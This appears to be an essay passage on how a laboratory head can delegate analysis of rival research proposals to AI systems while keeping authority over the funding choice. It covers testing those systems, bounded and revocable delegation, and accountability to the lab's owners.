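The head can hand over most of the work on proposals A and B to AI systems. They can check A's statistics, look up the track record of B's researchers, estimate each project's chance of success and search for a proposal C. She can test some of this work with planted errors and finished studies, and she should probably overrule the systems less often on questions where they have outperformed her.

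They can also narrow the decision left to her. On the two rival hierarchies' marks, the choice changes when tractability gets about 44 per cent of the weight, so she only has to decide whether the laboratory should give it more or less than that. An AI system can show her what each answer would have implied for the last twenty proposals, and predict which she would choose after a week's thought.

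If the charter answers the question, she should follow it or ask the owners to change it. If it doesn't, but leaves such choices to her, she can make this one herself or delegate it. For example, she could let an AI system fund projects up to a fixed sum, at a stated weighting, until the owners next meet. She has then authorised the weighting and can withdraw it. Neither she nor the system can gain the right to make this choice by showing that the system judges better than the owners do.

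If the owners ask in two years why the laboratory funded A, she can show them the system's analysis, but she will have to explain why she relied on it and why she weighted the two qualities as she did. She should also set a date now to reconsider whether A's question is still worth pursuing, because agents carrying out A without errors may give her no reason to ask.
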